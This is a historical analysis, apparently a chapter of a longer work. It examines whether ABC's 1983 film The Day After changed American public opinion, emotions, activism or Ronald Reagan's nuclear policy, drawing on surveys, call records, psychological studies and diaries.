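A film might not change people's opinions but still make them care more about the subject. From interviews in Knoxville, Miller and Quarles concluded that watching *The Day After* caused people to name nuclear issues as a primary concern. But it made no difference to how important they thought nuclear war was compared with issues such as crime and unemployment.

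These results are compatible, because the film could bring nuclear war to mind without moving it up people's list of priorities. Someone who has just watched Kansas City burn will readily mention nuclear war when asked what worries them. Asked whether it matters more than lay-offs at the local factory, they may give the same answer as they would have a month earlier.

Miller and Quarles asked people before the broadcast whether they intended to watch, and the causal claim depends on the answers. If intending viewers had already named nuclear war more often than everyone else, self-selection could explain the later difference, as it did the difference in discussion. However, the samples were small enough, at 92 interviews before and 232 after, that chance can produce a gap of up to twelve points on a question that divides people evenly. The effect on naming nuclear war was presumably large,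 since the study detected it, but a moderate change in the relative importance of nuclear war could have gone undetected.

In a panel survey published in the *Journal of Politics* in 1985, the political scientists Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman found that press coverage of the film and conversations about it had more influence than the film itself. Overpeck reads their study as further evidence that the film did not change opinions on policy, but notes their finding that it made nuclear war a more important political and social concern for many viewers.

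If most of any effect came from coverage and conversation, as Feldman and Sigelman's result suggests, much of it would have come before the first of the same-night survey's 510 interviews or after the last of the 418. The George Washington team would have missed that part even with a larger sample. The result also fits the amount of coverage. Besides its television appearances, Physicians for Social Responsibility had members on more than 100 radio programmes in the day before and after the broadcast, and the discussion with Shultz lasted ninety minutes. Many people probably spent longer hearing and talking about the film than watching it.

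### Polls in the press

The press polls gave similar results or, for the freeze movement, worse ones. A week after the broadcast, William Schneider wrote in the *Los Angeles Times* that the film had had little impact and that the public still wanted a freeze. *Time* reported a poll in which more people supported Reagan's nuclear defence policies after watching, and people thought a nuclear war less likely.

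The *Time* poll is the best support for the rally interpretation, since it concerns Reagan's policies rather than his name. But Overpeck reports no figures from it, and it conflicts with the same-night survey, in which the perceived likelihood of war did not change. The drop in expectations of war also has another possible explanation. Powell found that these expectations had been falling since 1982, so a poll would show a decline whenever its "before" figures were a few months old. This trend could not have affected the same-night survey.

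Later accounts of press polls can also differ. Overpeck writes that a late-1981 poll found three-quarters of Americans expecting a nuclear war within a few years. Underwood describes what is probably the same poll, by NBC and the Associated Press, but says that people expected the war in their lifetimes, which fits the other surveys of the time much better. The difference matters for judging the film's effect, because a public that expected war within a few years would have been far more frightened before the broadcast.

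Adams found the same lack of change in opinion in 1987 when he polled viewers of *Amerika*, a television series about a Soviet occupation, according to a column from the Ethics and Public Policy Center (1987).

### Why alarm did not change opinions on policy

Hopkins's papers show how a supporter of Reagan could accept everything in the film and keep his opinions. With the memorandum he enclosed an article that he hoped to publish in the *Wall Street Journal*. In it he warned other supporters of a strong defence not to mock the film's dialogue, attack ABC for showing it, complain about its politics, deny that a nuclear war could happen, or dispute how bad one would be. He conceded that nobody could win a nuclear war and that the film had settled that question. The remaining question was how to prevent one, and he thought that favoured Reagan.

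To make the point, he rewrote the plot so that a nuclear freeze is to blame for the war. In his version, Reagan announces a unilateral freeze the day after the broadcast and promises not to send the Pershing missiles to Europe. This emboldens the Soviet Union to close off West Berlin. The story then continues much as in the film, with a war in Germany that leads to the destruction of the United States and the Soviet Union.

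This illustrates why the film could not settle the argument, since the same pictures fit opposite theories of what causes a war. It is a much weaker argument against the freeze that people actually supported, because that freeze would also have bound the Soviet Union. The draft speech for Reagan did address a mutual freeze, arguing that it would leave thousands of warheads aimed at American cities, lock in a Soviet advantage and remove Moscow's reason to negotiate reductions. Supporters could have replied that a freeze was meant to come before reductions, but the film would not have helped them make that point.

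Some viewers responded much as Hopkins would have hoped. The *MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour* followed two families who had demonstrated on opposite sides of the nuclear arms debate. Gene Levy, who supported deterrence, called the film propaganda and said it had not changed his opinion. The Bartons, who supported a freeze, called it a slap in the face for complacent people and expected the public to become active. Overpeck points out that neither family could name a part of the film that supported or undermined its view. If many viewers reacted like this, some would have become firmer in favour of a freeze and others firmer against it, without changing the totals. But people who already demonstrate about nuclear weapons are the least likely to change their minds, so we can learn little from these families about viewers who had never given the subject much thought.

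### Telephone calls

Calling a television network or the White House takes more effort than answering a pollster, because the caller has to find a number and wait for an answer. If the film had moved people to act, the quickest sign would have been a surge in calls.

ABC counted 1,075 calls immediately after the broadcast. The Christian Science Monitor's *Citizens, scientists, US officials respond to 'The Day After'* reports that 662 supported the film, 393 opposed it and 20 asked for more information. Callers favoured the film by about five to three, but they were commenting on a television programme and not necessarily on arms policy. Only about one in 75,000 of the 80 million viewers called.

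There are conflicting accounts of the calls to the White House. Overpeck writes that so many people called that the switchboard operators needed a day to count them. His source is a *Los Angeles Times* article dated 21 November, the morning after the film. A reporter writing that night could have known that the White House did not yet have a total, but could hardly have known how long the count took. Waiting until the next day for a total would be normal for calls that came in late on a Sunday evening, so it is weak evidence of how many people called.

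The Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Telephone Call Tally Sheets (Comments)* (2019) contains about 38 of the forms that the call-takers filled in, along with several pages of handwritten sums. The library's index, *Selected Folders re 'The Day After'* (2018), lists the folder at 42 pages, so the digitised copy appears to be complete. On the sheets that are easy to read, the number of callers under each heading ranges from one to the low tens. The handwriting makes an exact total unreliable, but if each sheet covered between ten and thirty calls, the evening's total was between about 400 and 1,100. That would be roughly as many as ABC received, or fewer.

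The forms are much better evidence than the newspaper story, because the people who answered the telephones filled them out that evening. But they leave out anyone who got a busy signal or called on Monday, and some sheets may never have reached the folder. The number of attempted calls was therefore probably higher than the forms show, but the surviving record does not suggest that the public overwhelmed the White House.

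The forms are less useful as a measure of what callers thought. Each began with a script that thanked the caller and assured them that nothing mattered more to the president than preventing nuclear war. The call-taker then asked whether Reagan was "on the right track" in trying to reduce the number of nuclear weapons. Few people would say no to that, whatever they thought of the Pershing missiles. The form had headings for people who opposed both nuclear war and the president and for fear caused by the film, but none for people who wanted a freeze. At least one call-taker added that heading by hand, and others wrote in headings for people who objected to the film. Several of the legible sheets show more callers for Reagan than against him, but that proves little given the wording.

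Counselling services had prepared for a much larger response, but the hotlines for distressed viewers were largely silent. An operator in the Washington area said, "We anticipated a panic." The silence is good evidence that few people were in crisis, but not that viewers were calm, since most frightened people would talk to a spouse or a friend before a stranger. *Emotional Responses to a Televised Nuclear Holocaust Film* (1986), which surveyed parents by telephone the following night, also found that the film had not upset children very much overall.

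Crossen and colleagues also looked at communications to Congress and antinuclear groups, and concluded that the film had not started a new campaign against nuclear weapons.

### Vigils, meetings and recruits

People did act after the film, mostly where activists had organised events. In Lawrence, more than 500 people came to a candlelight vigil at the university's war memorial, and a group called Target Kansas City held one across the state line. More than 100 people joined a discussion at the Asbury United Methodist Church in Kansas City, Kansas, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology set aside four rooms for people to watch together. Lawrence's mayor, David Longhurst, offered the town as a site for disarmament talks between Reagan and Andropov.

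Falwell's Moral Majority, which opposed the film, threatened to boycott companies that had advertised during it, including Commodore Computers, Minolta and Dollar Rent a Car. The companies played down the threat and said they had wanted to reach a huge audience cheaply before Christmas.

These events show that the film gave existing groups an occasion to organise. To show that it also created new activists, a researcher would need to know how many people at the vigil had never attended anything similar, and how many of those newcomers came back. The groups were optimistic. Tina Krasover of the Nurses Alliance for Nuclear Arms Control predicted that the film would be "the B.C. and A.D. of the movement". Physicians for Social Responsibility wrote that more people seemed to want to learn about the issue and to help, but it cited no research. Organisers who had spent months preparing for the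 film had reason to see it as a success, and they were also the people most likely to meet viewers it had moved.

Overpeck is more favourable to the film than the surveys might suggest. He argues that it led many Americans to debate nuclear policy, and that some marched or joined freeze organisations. He also says that the film did not inspire public action by itself, because it arrived in the middle of an existing argument. Both claims can be true, but the existing argument makes the film's own effect hard to measure. Some of those who joined a freeze group that winter would have joined anyway, and he gives no membership figures from before and after the broadcast that would help show how many.

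Six months later, reporters and researchers were still looking for a lasting effect. Many educators and physicians had the impression that there was no measurable one. When a group of high-school students from the New York and Chicago areas met to discuss the film, one senior, who would vote for the first time that autumn, said nuclear weapons would be a major factor in that vote, partly because of the film. Another student said he and his friends had talked about the film for a few days, got tired of it, and now considered it a "flop".

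## Fear, hope and the sense of control after the broadcast

Most of the polls asked about arms policy, so they could not show whether the film left people more frightened, less hopeful or more ready to act. The psychologists Schofield and Pavelchak asked about all three in their household survey. They concluded that the film and the controversy around it had a substantial effect, contrary to the impression reports of the polls had given.

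### The household survey

The researchers questioned the same people before and after the broadcast, including those who had not watched it. They wrote about the film as a media event in *American Psychologist* in 1985 and published these results in 1989.

| Measure | Change after the broadcast |
|---|---|
| Salience | People thought about nuclear war more |
| Feelings | More passive ones, such as hopelessness |
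| Estimated chance of a nuclear war | Changed |
| Estimated chance of surviving one | Lower |
| Wish to survive one | Weaker |
| Sense of efficacy | Weaker |
| Intention to take part in antinuclear activities | Stronger, especially among viewers |

Schofield and Pavelchak described the reactions as depressive because people had become more passive and more pessimistic. If people's estimates of the chance of war had risen, they presumably would have listed that among the depressive changes. They did not, so the estimates may have fallen, as they did in the *Time* poll.

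Some of the pessimism may simply reflect what people learned from the film. Fiske describes similar results from other researchers, including Stuart Oskamp and colleagues. After the film, people expected fewer shelters, worse medical care, less food, more social chaos and less chance of rebuilding the country. *The Day After* depicts most of these failures. A viewer who has watched Oakes sicken from radiation has reason to think that surviving the explosions would be worse than dying in them, and can think so without being depressed. The weaker sense of efficacy is harder to explain this way, because the film doesn't address what a citizen could do to prevent a war.

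### Why people who had not watched changed too

Viewers and non-viewers alike thought about nuclear war more, felt more hopeless about it and had less wish to survive it. Schofield and Pavelchak suggested that the publicity and controversy contributed to these changes, and Oskamp's team attributed the rise in salience to the coverage rather than the film. That is plausible, since people who skipped the film could still have spent a week hearing about it.

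But the first interview or the news could also have affected both groups. The Soviet Union walked out of the Geneva talks on intermediate-range missiles on 23 November, three days after the broadcast. Anyone who answered the second set of questions after that had a new reason to feel hopeless, whether or not they had seen the film.

Studies of students produced different results for non-viewers. Nelson and Slem found significant changes in anxiety and in beliefs about harm only among students who had seen the film. This is limited evidence against an effect of the publicity, because if only a few of the 370 students had skipped the film, a similar rise among them could easily have failed to reach statistical significance.

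Steyaert reported a change in the opposite direction. The 63 undergraduates who took the tests twice rated concepts on scales between pairs of opposites, marked how far they agreed with statements, and answered questions about locus of control, which is the extent to which people think they, and not luck or other people, determine what happens to them. Viewers felt more negative about nuclear weapons after the film, while non-viewers became more favourable towards nuclear war. Steyaert thought the surrounding programmes had made non-viewers think about nuclear war, but less negatively than viewers did. Students who had heard officials defend deterrence but had not seen the film might well have reacted like this. The non-viewers may still have opposed nuclear war, because a student who moves from "extremely bad" to "very bad" on such scales counts as more favourable.

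A doctoral study at the University of Connecticut, *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, compared people who had and had not seen the film, and found no effect on attitudes or behaviour. The comparison could have produced the same result if the publicity had already affected both groups. The study also found that people with a greater sense of control over political events were more likely to watch. A survey taken only afterwards could therefore miss a drop in viewers' sense of control, because they had more to begin with and might still have had as much as the non-viewers.

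### Less hope, more willingness to act

The survey's strangest result is that people felt less able to help prevent a war but were more likely to say they would try. People who act usually think that acting works. Fiske reports that Wolf, Gregory and Stephan found that people intended to take part in antinuclear activities if they thought they were capable of political action and that such action was effective. People were also more likely to intend this if they thought a nuclear war was likely and would be severe. Schofield and Pavelchak themselves had found a substantial correlation between efficacy and intention.

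However, a correlation between people does not mean that the two things must rise and fall together. Intention has several causes, and the film may have strengthened some of them more than it weakened the sense of efficacy. Suppose that Ruth, the imaginary bookkeeper in Des Moines, is deciding whether to spend an evening at a freeze meeting. Let *d* be the amount by which she thinks her going would reduce the probability of war, *H* the harm that a war would do, and *c* what the evening costs her. Going is worthwhile if

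*d* × *H* > *c*

If the film makes her think her influence is 20% smaller but the harm from a war 50% greater, the left side becomes 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 times what it was. She may now decide to go, even though she thinks her going is less likely to make a difference. The harm cancelled when she compared a freeze with an arms build-up because it was on both sides, but here it is only on the left, since what she gives up by spending an evening there doesn't depend on how bad a war would be. The film could therefore make her more willing to act without changing her opinion of either policy.

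The averages might instead combine different people, some who lost faith in their influence and others who made plans. An experiment in the Connecticut dissertation makes this more plausible, because messages about nuclear arms that were meant to frighten people increased activism among women and reduced it among men. If the film did something similar, the average would understate its effect on both groups.

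Stating an intention also takes little effort, and respondents who had answered two sets of questions about nuclear war might have thought that planning to act was the respectable answer. Some viewers did call an antinuclear group's toll-free number or contact Physicians for Social Responsibility, but Fiske reports that they mainly wanted information. People can ask for that without believing that citizens can prevent a war.

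Steyaert had predicted that the film would make viewers less inclined to try to stop a nuclear war, because it frightened them without showing a clear way to remove the threat. Schofield and Pavelchak's results contradict this prediction but support the reasoning behind it, since viewers did come away feeling less able to help. The lack of a surge in calls and letters after the broadcast is not evidence that viewers became less willing to act, because most people had done nothing about nuclear weapons before it either.

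### How long the feelings lasted

Before the broadcast, the American Psychiatric Association and the American Academy of Pediatrics, among others, warned of psychological side effects, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency added staff. Daniel, Wolff and Smith (1987), in *War of the Worlds Revisited*, tested whether the film changed people's moods, and for how long. Of the 37 people they recruited, 19 watched at a Unitarian church, nine in a medical school classroom and nine at home. All but three had been to college, and 13 were active in groups raising awareness of nuclear war.

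Everyone filled in two standard questionnaires immediately before and after the film. One has twenty statements about how anxious a person feels at that moment and is scored from 20 to 80. The other is a checklist of adjectives that measures anxiety, depression and hostility. The participants were to fill in both again at home at 8 p.m. three days later, and 19 did.

| Average score | All: before | All: right after | Those who answered again: before | Right after | Three days later |
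|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (20 statements) | 40.9 | 54.7 | 43.8 | 55.5 | 42.2 |
| Anxiety (checklist) | 7.0 | 11.9 | 10.1 | 12.9 | 7.2 |
| Depression | 12.3 | 20.6 | 15.9 | 20.1 | 14.8 |
| Hostility | 8.0 | 12.6 | 9.3 | 13.2 | 10.5 |

The immediate rises were large, and each would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand. On the twenty statements, 28 people became more anxious and four became less anxious. Three days later, the scores were close to their starting levels. Daniel and colleagues found this reassuring but warned that the people who answered again might not be typical of the group.

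The researchers' own figures suggest that they were right to worry about who answered the follow-up. Depression scores rose by about eight points in the whole group but by only about four among the people who later answered again, so they must have risen by much more than eight among those who did not. The other three scores show the same pattern, though the differences are smaller. The evidence of recovery therefore comes from the people whom the film had upset less.

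The baseline is doubtful too. Respondents who answered again scored lower on the anxiety checklist three days after the film than just before it. Weeks of warnings had probably already made them nervous. If so, the change in scores underestimates how much the whole event raised anxiety, because some of the rise came before the first questionnaire.

Researchers disagreed about how the warnings affected viewers. Daniel and colleagues thought that the publicity had let viewers prepare themselves and that, together with the commercial breaks, it had made clear to everyone that the film was fiction. They contrasted this with the panic that followed Orson Welles's 1938 radio play *The War of the Worlds*, although historians now doubt that the panic was widespread. But Fiske cites an experiment by Baumann and colleagues in which expecting the film to be upsetting probably made it more upsetting.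 In a conference paper, Cross and Saxe (1984), who surveyed 435 randomly chosen people in the Boston area, also suspected a self-fulfilling prophecy among people who watched because they expected the film to have a great effect.

Daniel and colleagues also compared their results with earlier studies of other films. Depression rose more among viewers of *The Day After* (7.0 points for men and 7.9 for women) than among students who had watched a documentary about a slaughterhouse (4.5 and 5.5). But men's anxiety rose less than that of male students who had watched a film of accidents in a woodworking shop (11.2 points against 14.0). The anxiety figures for women are unreliable, because the article gives two different values for the women who watched *The Day After*, one of which is identical to the value for women who watched the woodworking film. Even the comparison between men is weak, because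 one group had only thirteen men. The result for men fits the idea that people fear a sawblade because they can imagine their own hand under it, whereas the destruction of a country is too large to take in, but it also fits the simpler idea that *The Day After* made people more sad than nervous.

Other studies found effects that lasted longer than three days. Oskamp's team found an emotional impact that lasted at least a couple of weeks. Joseph Reser, an Australian researcher, and Schofield and Pavelchak found that people thought about nuclear war more than usual for several weeks before the effect faded. These results are consistent with the recovery in mood, since someone who feels cheerful again may still worry about nuclear war more than they did a month ago.

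### Children

Schools and psychologists had worried most about young children. For *Emotional Responses to a Televised Nuclear Holocaust Film*, Joanne Cantor, Barbara Wilson and Cynthia Hoffner telephoned a random sample of parents with children between three and eighteen on the night after the broadcast. They expected older children to be more upset, because young children react mainly to what they see, and the meaning matters more as children get older. *The Day After* frightens viewers largely through the idea that nuclear war could happen, which a four-year-old can hardly grasp.

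As predicted, parents' answers indicated that the film affected teenagers most and the youngest children least, although it did not upset children much overall. The advice to keep the youngest away may therefore have protected the children who needed it least, while teenagers could watch alone.

Parents are imperfect witnesses to their children's feelings, especially those of adolescents. In research that Fiske reviews, most families did not discuss nuclear issues, and college students' views resembled those they imagined their parents held, but not their parents' actual views. Parents may have known just as little about what their teenagers felt. Selection may also have lowered the figures, because parents who had kept a child from watching were more likely than others to have found the film upsetting themselves. The survey therefore could not show how the children of the most worried parents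 would have reacted.

In *The Day After: A Preliminary Report on Its Effects on Children*, Chavez, Hamilton and Keilin (1986) collected data directly from 126 pupils in the second to sixth grades, roughly seven to twelve years old. The children's fears of nuclear war responded to events around them and varied with their stage of development. This agrees with the parents' reports, but the authors called their data preliminary, and the children could have been responding to the news as well as to the film.

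### Concern or despair

Freeze groups hoped the film would make people worry enough to act and feared it would make them give up. Diamond and Bachman's distinction between nuclear concern and nuclear despair suits these two reactions, but they published it in 1986, too late to shape the 1983 questionnaires, so the results can fit their categories only roughly.

Concern about nuclear war clearly rose for a few weeks. People thought about it more often and were much less likely to say they put it out of their minds.

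The film seems to have strengthened one of the two beliefs that make up nuclear despair, the one about humanity's survival. People became more pessimistic about their own chances of surviving a nuclear war, the proportion of people who would survive and the prospects of rebuilding. The evidence that the film made annihilation seem more likely is weak. The despairing students held both beliefs, but a viewer could come away convinced that a nuclear war would destroy everything and still think such a war improbable.

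The increase in hopelessness looks more like despair, but it did not have the consequences that despair had in Diamond and Bachman's data, which Powell summarises from surveys of high-school seniors between 1975 and 1984. The despairing students distrusted political institutions, avoided mainstream politics, and were more likely to feel worthless, cut off from their communities and dissatisfied with life. Schofield and Pavelchak's respondents, by contrast, were more inclined to act after the broadcast. Powell's definition of despair includes political apathy, so by that definition the film did not cause despair, at least judging by respondents' intentions.

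The most likely reason for the difference is that the students' despair was part of a settled outlook. A teenager who feels worthless may expect the worst of the world and avoid politics for the same underlying reason, without either causing the other. A few weeks of gloom after a film would then have little effect on anyone's interest in politics. But the hopelessness still did some harm. In the studies Fiske reviews, activists were sometimes more worried and angrier than other people, but less hopeless. The film moved viewers towards the activists' bleak view of the chances of surviving a nuclear war but, by Schofield and Pavelchak's measure, away from the activists' belief that citizens could prevent one.

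### Why the polls stayed flat

None of this contradicts the polls on arms policy, because Schofield and Pavelchak also found no change in policy preferences. Fiske cites their work, along with research by ten other teams and two press reports, as finding no such change. The strongest evidence that feelings changed without a change in policy attitudes comes from their survey, which found both results among the same people.

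Agreement among so many teams also makes up for some of the weakness of each study. A small survey can easily miss a real shift of a few points, but if each of the eleven had only a one-in-five chance of detecting it, all eleven would miss it about one time in twelve (0.8¹¹ ≈ 0.09). This calculation overstates the strength of the evidence, because several teams questioned only students and they did not all ask about the same policies. Fiske's review also included unpublished papers, which helps because researchers often don't publish studies that find nothing.

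Fiske's explanation is that an event that makes an issue salient strengthens people's existing reactions. Those who pictured nuclear war as terrible pictured it as worse, and those who worried a little worried more. Most people already supported a mutual freeze, so there were few left to convert, and the film gave no reason to prefer one policy to another. The explanation fits most of the findings, but it would fit almost any finding in which people moved further in the direction they already leaned. To test it, researchers would have needed to measure how strongly people held their policy views and check whether both supporters and opponents of the freeze became firmer.

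Differences in question wording can explain another apparent conflict. Crossen and colleagues found that people thought nuclear war no more severe after the film than before, while other teams found them more pessimistic about survival, food and medical care. People who already expected the worst could still learn about specific hardships, such as a lack of anaesthetics.

Timing might explain why the same-night survey found no change in how far people felt able to influence war and peace, while Schofield and Pavelchak found a fall. Respondents on the Sunday night had only an hour or two to think, and nobody in the programme they had just seen discussed politics. A sense of helplessness might take longer to develop, particularly if it came from days of hearing experts disagree.

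Timing does not explain Fiske's conclusion, though. Her review covered studies done up to months after the broadcast, and she wrote that the film had essentially no effect on people's sense of efficacy or on how likely they thought a war was. Schofield and Pavelchak reported changes in both. Fiske drew on the 1984 conference version of their work and thanked both of them for comments on her draft. Perhaps the effects appeared only in their later analysis, or she gave more weight to the studies that had found no effect. The disagreement about efficacy matters more than the one about the likelihood of war to anyone who hopes to mobilise an audience.

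## Reagan, the arms talks and the fading of the freeze movement, 1983 to 1987

Even if *The Day After* left public opinion on arms policy unchanged, it could have changed Ronald Reagan's mind. He watched it at Camp David on 10 October 1983, 41 days before the public saw it. Four years later he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty to destroy a whole class of nuclear missiles. Popular accounts often connect the film to the treaty. Lowry writes in the CNN story *How 'The Day After' brought Americans together* that the film "almost surely contributed to hastening the end of the Cold War".

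### What Reagan wrote and said about the film

Reagan (1983) wrote in his *Diary Entry* for that day that the film was powerfully done and very effective, and that it "left me greatly depressed". He noted that ABC had not yet sold any of its 25 advertising spots and he could see why. He could not say whether the film would help the "anti nukes". His own reaction was that the country had to do all it could "to have a deterrent & to see there is never a nuclear war".

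Writers who think the film changed Reagan tend to quote only the part of his diary entry about feeling depressed, as David Craig does in a 2023 article for *Military History Now* that summarises his book, *Apocalypse Television*. The rest of the entry matters more for policy, because there Reagan draws the lesson that a supporter of deterrence would. He reacted much like Ruth's imaginary neighbour, who came away wanting more missiles.

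A reaction recorded the same day may later fade or deepen. Some accounts say that Reagan stayed gloomy for days and that aides brought in Richard Perle, a hawkish Pentagon official, to talk to him. If so, not everyone in the White House heard about it. In the memorandum held by the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library, written more than three weeks after the Camp David screening, Kevin Hopkins was still urging Edwin Meese to make sure that both Meese and the president saw the film.

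Two days before the broadcast, Reagan was treating the film as a public relations problem. In his diary entry for 18 November he called it "anti-nuke" propaganda and wrote that "we're going to take it over" and say it showed why the administration must keep on with its policies. He added that George Shultz would appear on ABC straight after it. On 22 November he told reporters that the film was "well-handled" but, as Overpeck quotes him, "didn't say anything we didn't already know". That comment is weak evidence of whether the film changed his mind, because presidents seldom admit such a thing in public. The diary is better evidence, although Reagan may have expected historians to read it.

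He also went ahead with the policy the freeze movement most wanted to stop. The first new American missiles arrived in Europe that November, and the Soviet Union walked out of the Geneva talks on 23 November. That morning, according to a transcript from the Reagan Library (1983), Reagan told reporters that American deterrence was strong enough to prevent a nuclear war. He said he was disappointed by the walkout but expected the Soviets to return, and he promised to do everything he could to bring them back. He cited a plan to withdraw 1,400 more short- and medium-range nuclear weapons as proof of good faith. Overpeck notes that freeze advocates thought the warheads the administration had removed from Europe were too old to matter.

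The best evidence that the film affected policy is in Reagan's 1990 memoir. In Overpeck's summary, Reagan wrote that the film showed him nobody could win a nuclear war. When he learned that some people in the American and Soviet armed forces thought otherwise, he ordered faster research on missile defence, which he considered the best hope of preventing a war. He also kept insisting on the missiles in Europe because he believed they would push the Soviets back to the negotiating table. Overpeck concludes that the film had no immediately noticeable impact on Reagan's foreign policy. If the memoir is right, the film made him keener on missile defence, which most freeze activists opposed. But he had announced that programme in March 1983, almost seven months before he saw the film, so at most the film sped it up.

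### The case that Reagan changed course

The argument that the film influenced Reagan depends mainly on what came next. In a televised speech on 16 January 1984, he called for dialogue with the Soviet Union and imagined an American couple, Jim and Sally, sheltering from the rain with a Soviet couple, Ivan and Anya, and discovering how much they had in common. Ten months earlier he had called the Soviet Union an evil empire. Craig sees the speeches of early 1984 as a stark reversal in rhetoric and policy, which he attributes to the events of the previous autumn, "including the impact of watching *The Day After*".

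The political scientist Beth Fischer made the best-known scholarly case in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997). Gorbachev, whom many accounts credit with the thaw, can't have caused the speech, because he took power fourteen months after it, in March 1985. Fischer argues that three experiences in the autumn of 1983 made nuclear war seem real to a president who already hated nuclear weapons: the film, a Pentagon briefing on the American war plan, and Able Archer, a NATO exercise that some Soviet officials may have mistaken for preparations for an attack. Neither she nor Craig claims that the film was enough by itself.

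Reagan had a simpler reason to sound friendlier in January 1984, since he was about to run for re-election. The MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour reported that his advisers told journalists the speech was meant to dispel the impression that he was warlike, which they feared could hurt him in an election year. The content of the speech changed less than the tone. Reagan said that nuclear arsenals were "far too high", but also that stronger American deterrence had made the world safer. He was still relying on deterrence, as he had been when he wrote his diary entry about the film.

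The order of events helps to separate the explanations.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 1981 | Reagan offers to cancel the new missiles for Europe if the Soviet Union scraps its own intermediate-range missiles |
| 26 February 1982 | Officials brief Reagan on the nuclear war plan |
| April 1982 | In a radio address, Reagan says that nobody can win a nuclear war and nobody must fight one |
| February 1983 | Shultz brings the Soviet ambassador to the White House for a private talk with Reagan |
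| March 1983 | Reagan makes the "evil empire" speech and announces the missile defence programme |
| 10 October 1983 | Reagan watches *The Day After* |
| 7–11 November 1983 | NATO holds Able Archer |
| 18 November 1983 | The Pentagon briefs Reagan on a new war plan |
| 20 November 1983 | ABC broadcasts the film |
| 16 January 1984 | Reagan makes the conciliatory speech |
| March 1985 | Gorbachev becomes Soviet leader, and arms talks resume |
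| 8 December 1987 | Reagan and Gorbachev sign the INF treaty |

Reagan was already making conciliatory moves before he saw the film, so "reversal" is probably too strong a word. In 1982 and 1983 he combined harsh speeches with offers to negotiate. From early 1984 he made fewer harsh speeches, which is a smaller change than a reversal but still needs explaining.

### The briefing and the exercise

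In his diary entry of 18 November, Reagan gave the Pentagon briefing more weight than the film. He described "a most sobering experience" in the White House situation room with Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They took him through the complete American plan for responding to a nuclear attack, which the chiefs had spent two years preparing at his request. In his memoir, Reagan compared the events in the briefing with those in the film, which is why Fischer and others treat the two together. The diary entry, written on the day, mentions both without connecting them, though a viewer who has seen Kansas City burn may well hear casualty estimates differently.

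Reagan had already sat through a detailed briefing on the war plans on 26 February 1982, just before a large Pentagon exercise called IVY LEAGUE 82, as History News Network reports. Some accounts exaggerate how new the later briefing was to him. The Week's *The Soviet War Scare of 1983* calls it his first on the war plans, and says officials told him that even a winnable nuclear war would cost at least 60 million lives. *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War*, from the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, describes how an aide, Thomas Reed, stage-managed the 1982 sessions. The briefing outline included an estimate that a massive Soviet attack could kill some 80 million Americans if the country had no civil defence. Reagan had therefore known the scale of the losses for more than a year and a half before he watched the film, which weakens the claim that either the film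 or the later briefing taught him how bad a nuclear war would be, although either could have made him feel it more.

During the Able Archer exercise, NATO officers practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The declassified evidence does not go as far as Craig, who writes that the Soviet Union was seconds away from launching a world war and that its leader, Yuri Andropov, had his finger on the controls. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which had access to secret American records, concluded that the United States might have inadvertently put its relations with Moscow on "a hair trigger". The National Security Archive, which fought for twelve years to get this report released, considers it the strongest evidence that the danger was real. The CIA had played the danger down in 1984, and historians still argue about it. A CIA journal article, also published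 by the Archive, calls the Soviet fears exaggerated but "scarcely insane".

The argument may last a long time because some of the records are hard to get. According to the National Security Archive's *The Censored History of Able Archer 83*, the State Department removed 15 pages on Able Archer from a volume of its official history and republished it.

What Reagan believed, and when, matters more to explaining why he changed than how close the world came to war. In his diary on 18 November, a week after the Able Archer exercise ended, he wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that the United States ought to tell them, without being soft on them, that nobody intended to attack. He and Shultz had also discussed setting up a small group of experts to help open channels to Moscow. The entry does not mention the exercise, so his concern may have come from other intelligence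 or from the months of hostility since the Soviet Union shot down the Korean airliner.

He was still undecided the following March, when he asked Arthur Hartman, his ambassador in Moscow, whether Soviet leaders really feared the United States or were just making propaganda. After seeing the intelligence on the war scare, he thought that "maybe they are scared of us" and wanted to meet them and find out, according to the National Security Archive (2013). This is the best-documented change in his thinking in the period, and it concerns Soviet intentions, which the film barely deals with. It would also have given him a new reason to negotiate, because if the Soviets were arming out of fear, reassurance might work where threats did not. Being reminded how terrible a nuclear war would be gave him no such reason, since he already knew that and had concluded that he needed a deterrent.

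### What Reagan already believed

Reagan disliked nuclear weapons long before 1983. The Washington Times (2009), reviewing a book by his former advisers Martin and Annelise Anderson, reports that before he became president he opposed the SALT II treaty because it only slowed the growth of arsenals when the two countries should be reducing them. He told a journalist that there was "something so immoral" about safety that depended on each side's ability to destroy the other, and Time's *The Alternative Is So Terrible* presents this distaste as the basis of his missile defence programme. The Andersons admired Reagan, so they had some reason to present him as a lifelong peacemaker. The objection to SALT II also suited a candidate who wanted more weapons in the meantime.

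Craig agrees that Reagan wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, but thinks his staff kept this wish well hidden. The address that Hopkins drafted for him suggests otherwise. It was meant for the largest audience Reagan could hope for, and in it he proposes to reduce and "ultimately dismantle completely" both countries' arsenals. Hopkins, an aide who wanted to protect the president's policies, clearly did not see abolition as a secret.

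Reagan's most famous statement about nuclear war, that it "can never be won and must never be fought", is older than supporters of *The Day After* sometimes suppose. He said almost the same thing in a radio address in April 1982, in which he also told people who protested against nuclear war that he was with them. Stimson Center's *The Canonical Affirmation* (2019) traces the statement to his speech to the Japanese parliament on 11 November 1983, and says it is hard to name a television programme that did more to make the public and the president aware of nuclear danger. He gave that speech a month after watching the film at Camp David, but the 1982 address weakens it as evidence of the film's influence.

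### Gorbachev and the treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) treaty required both countries to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, including the Pershing missiles whose arrival had ended the talks in 1983. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

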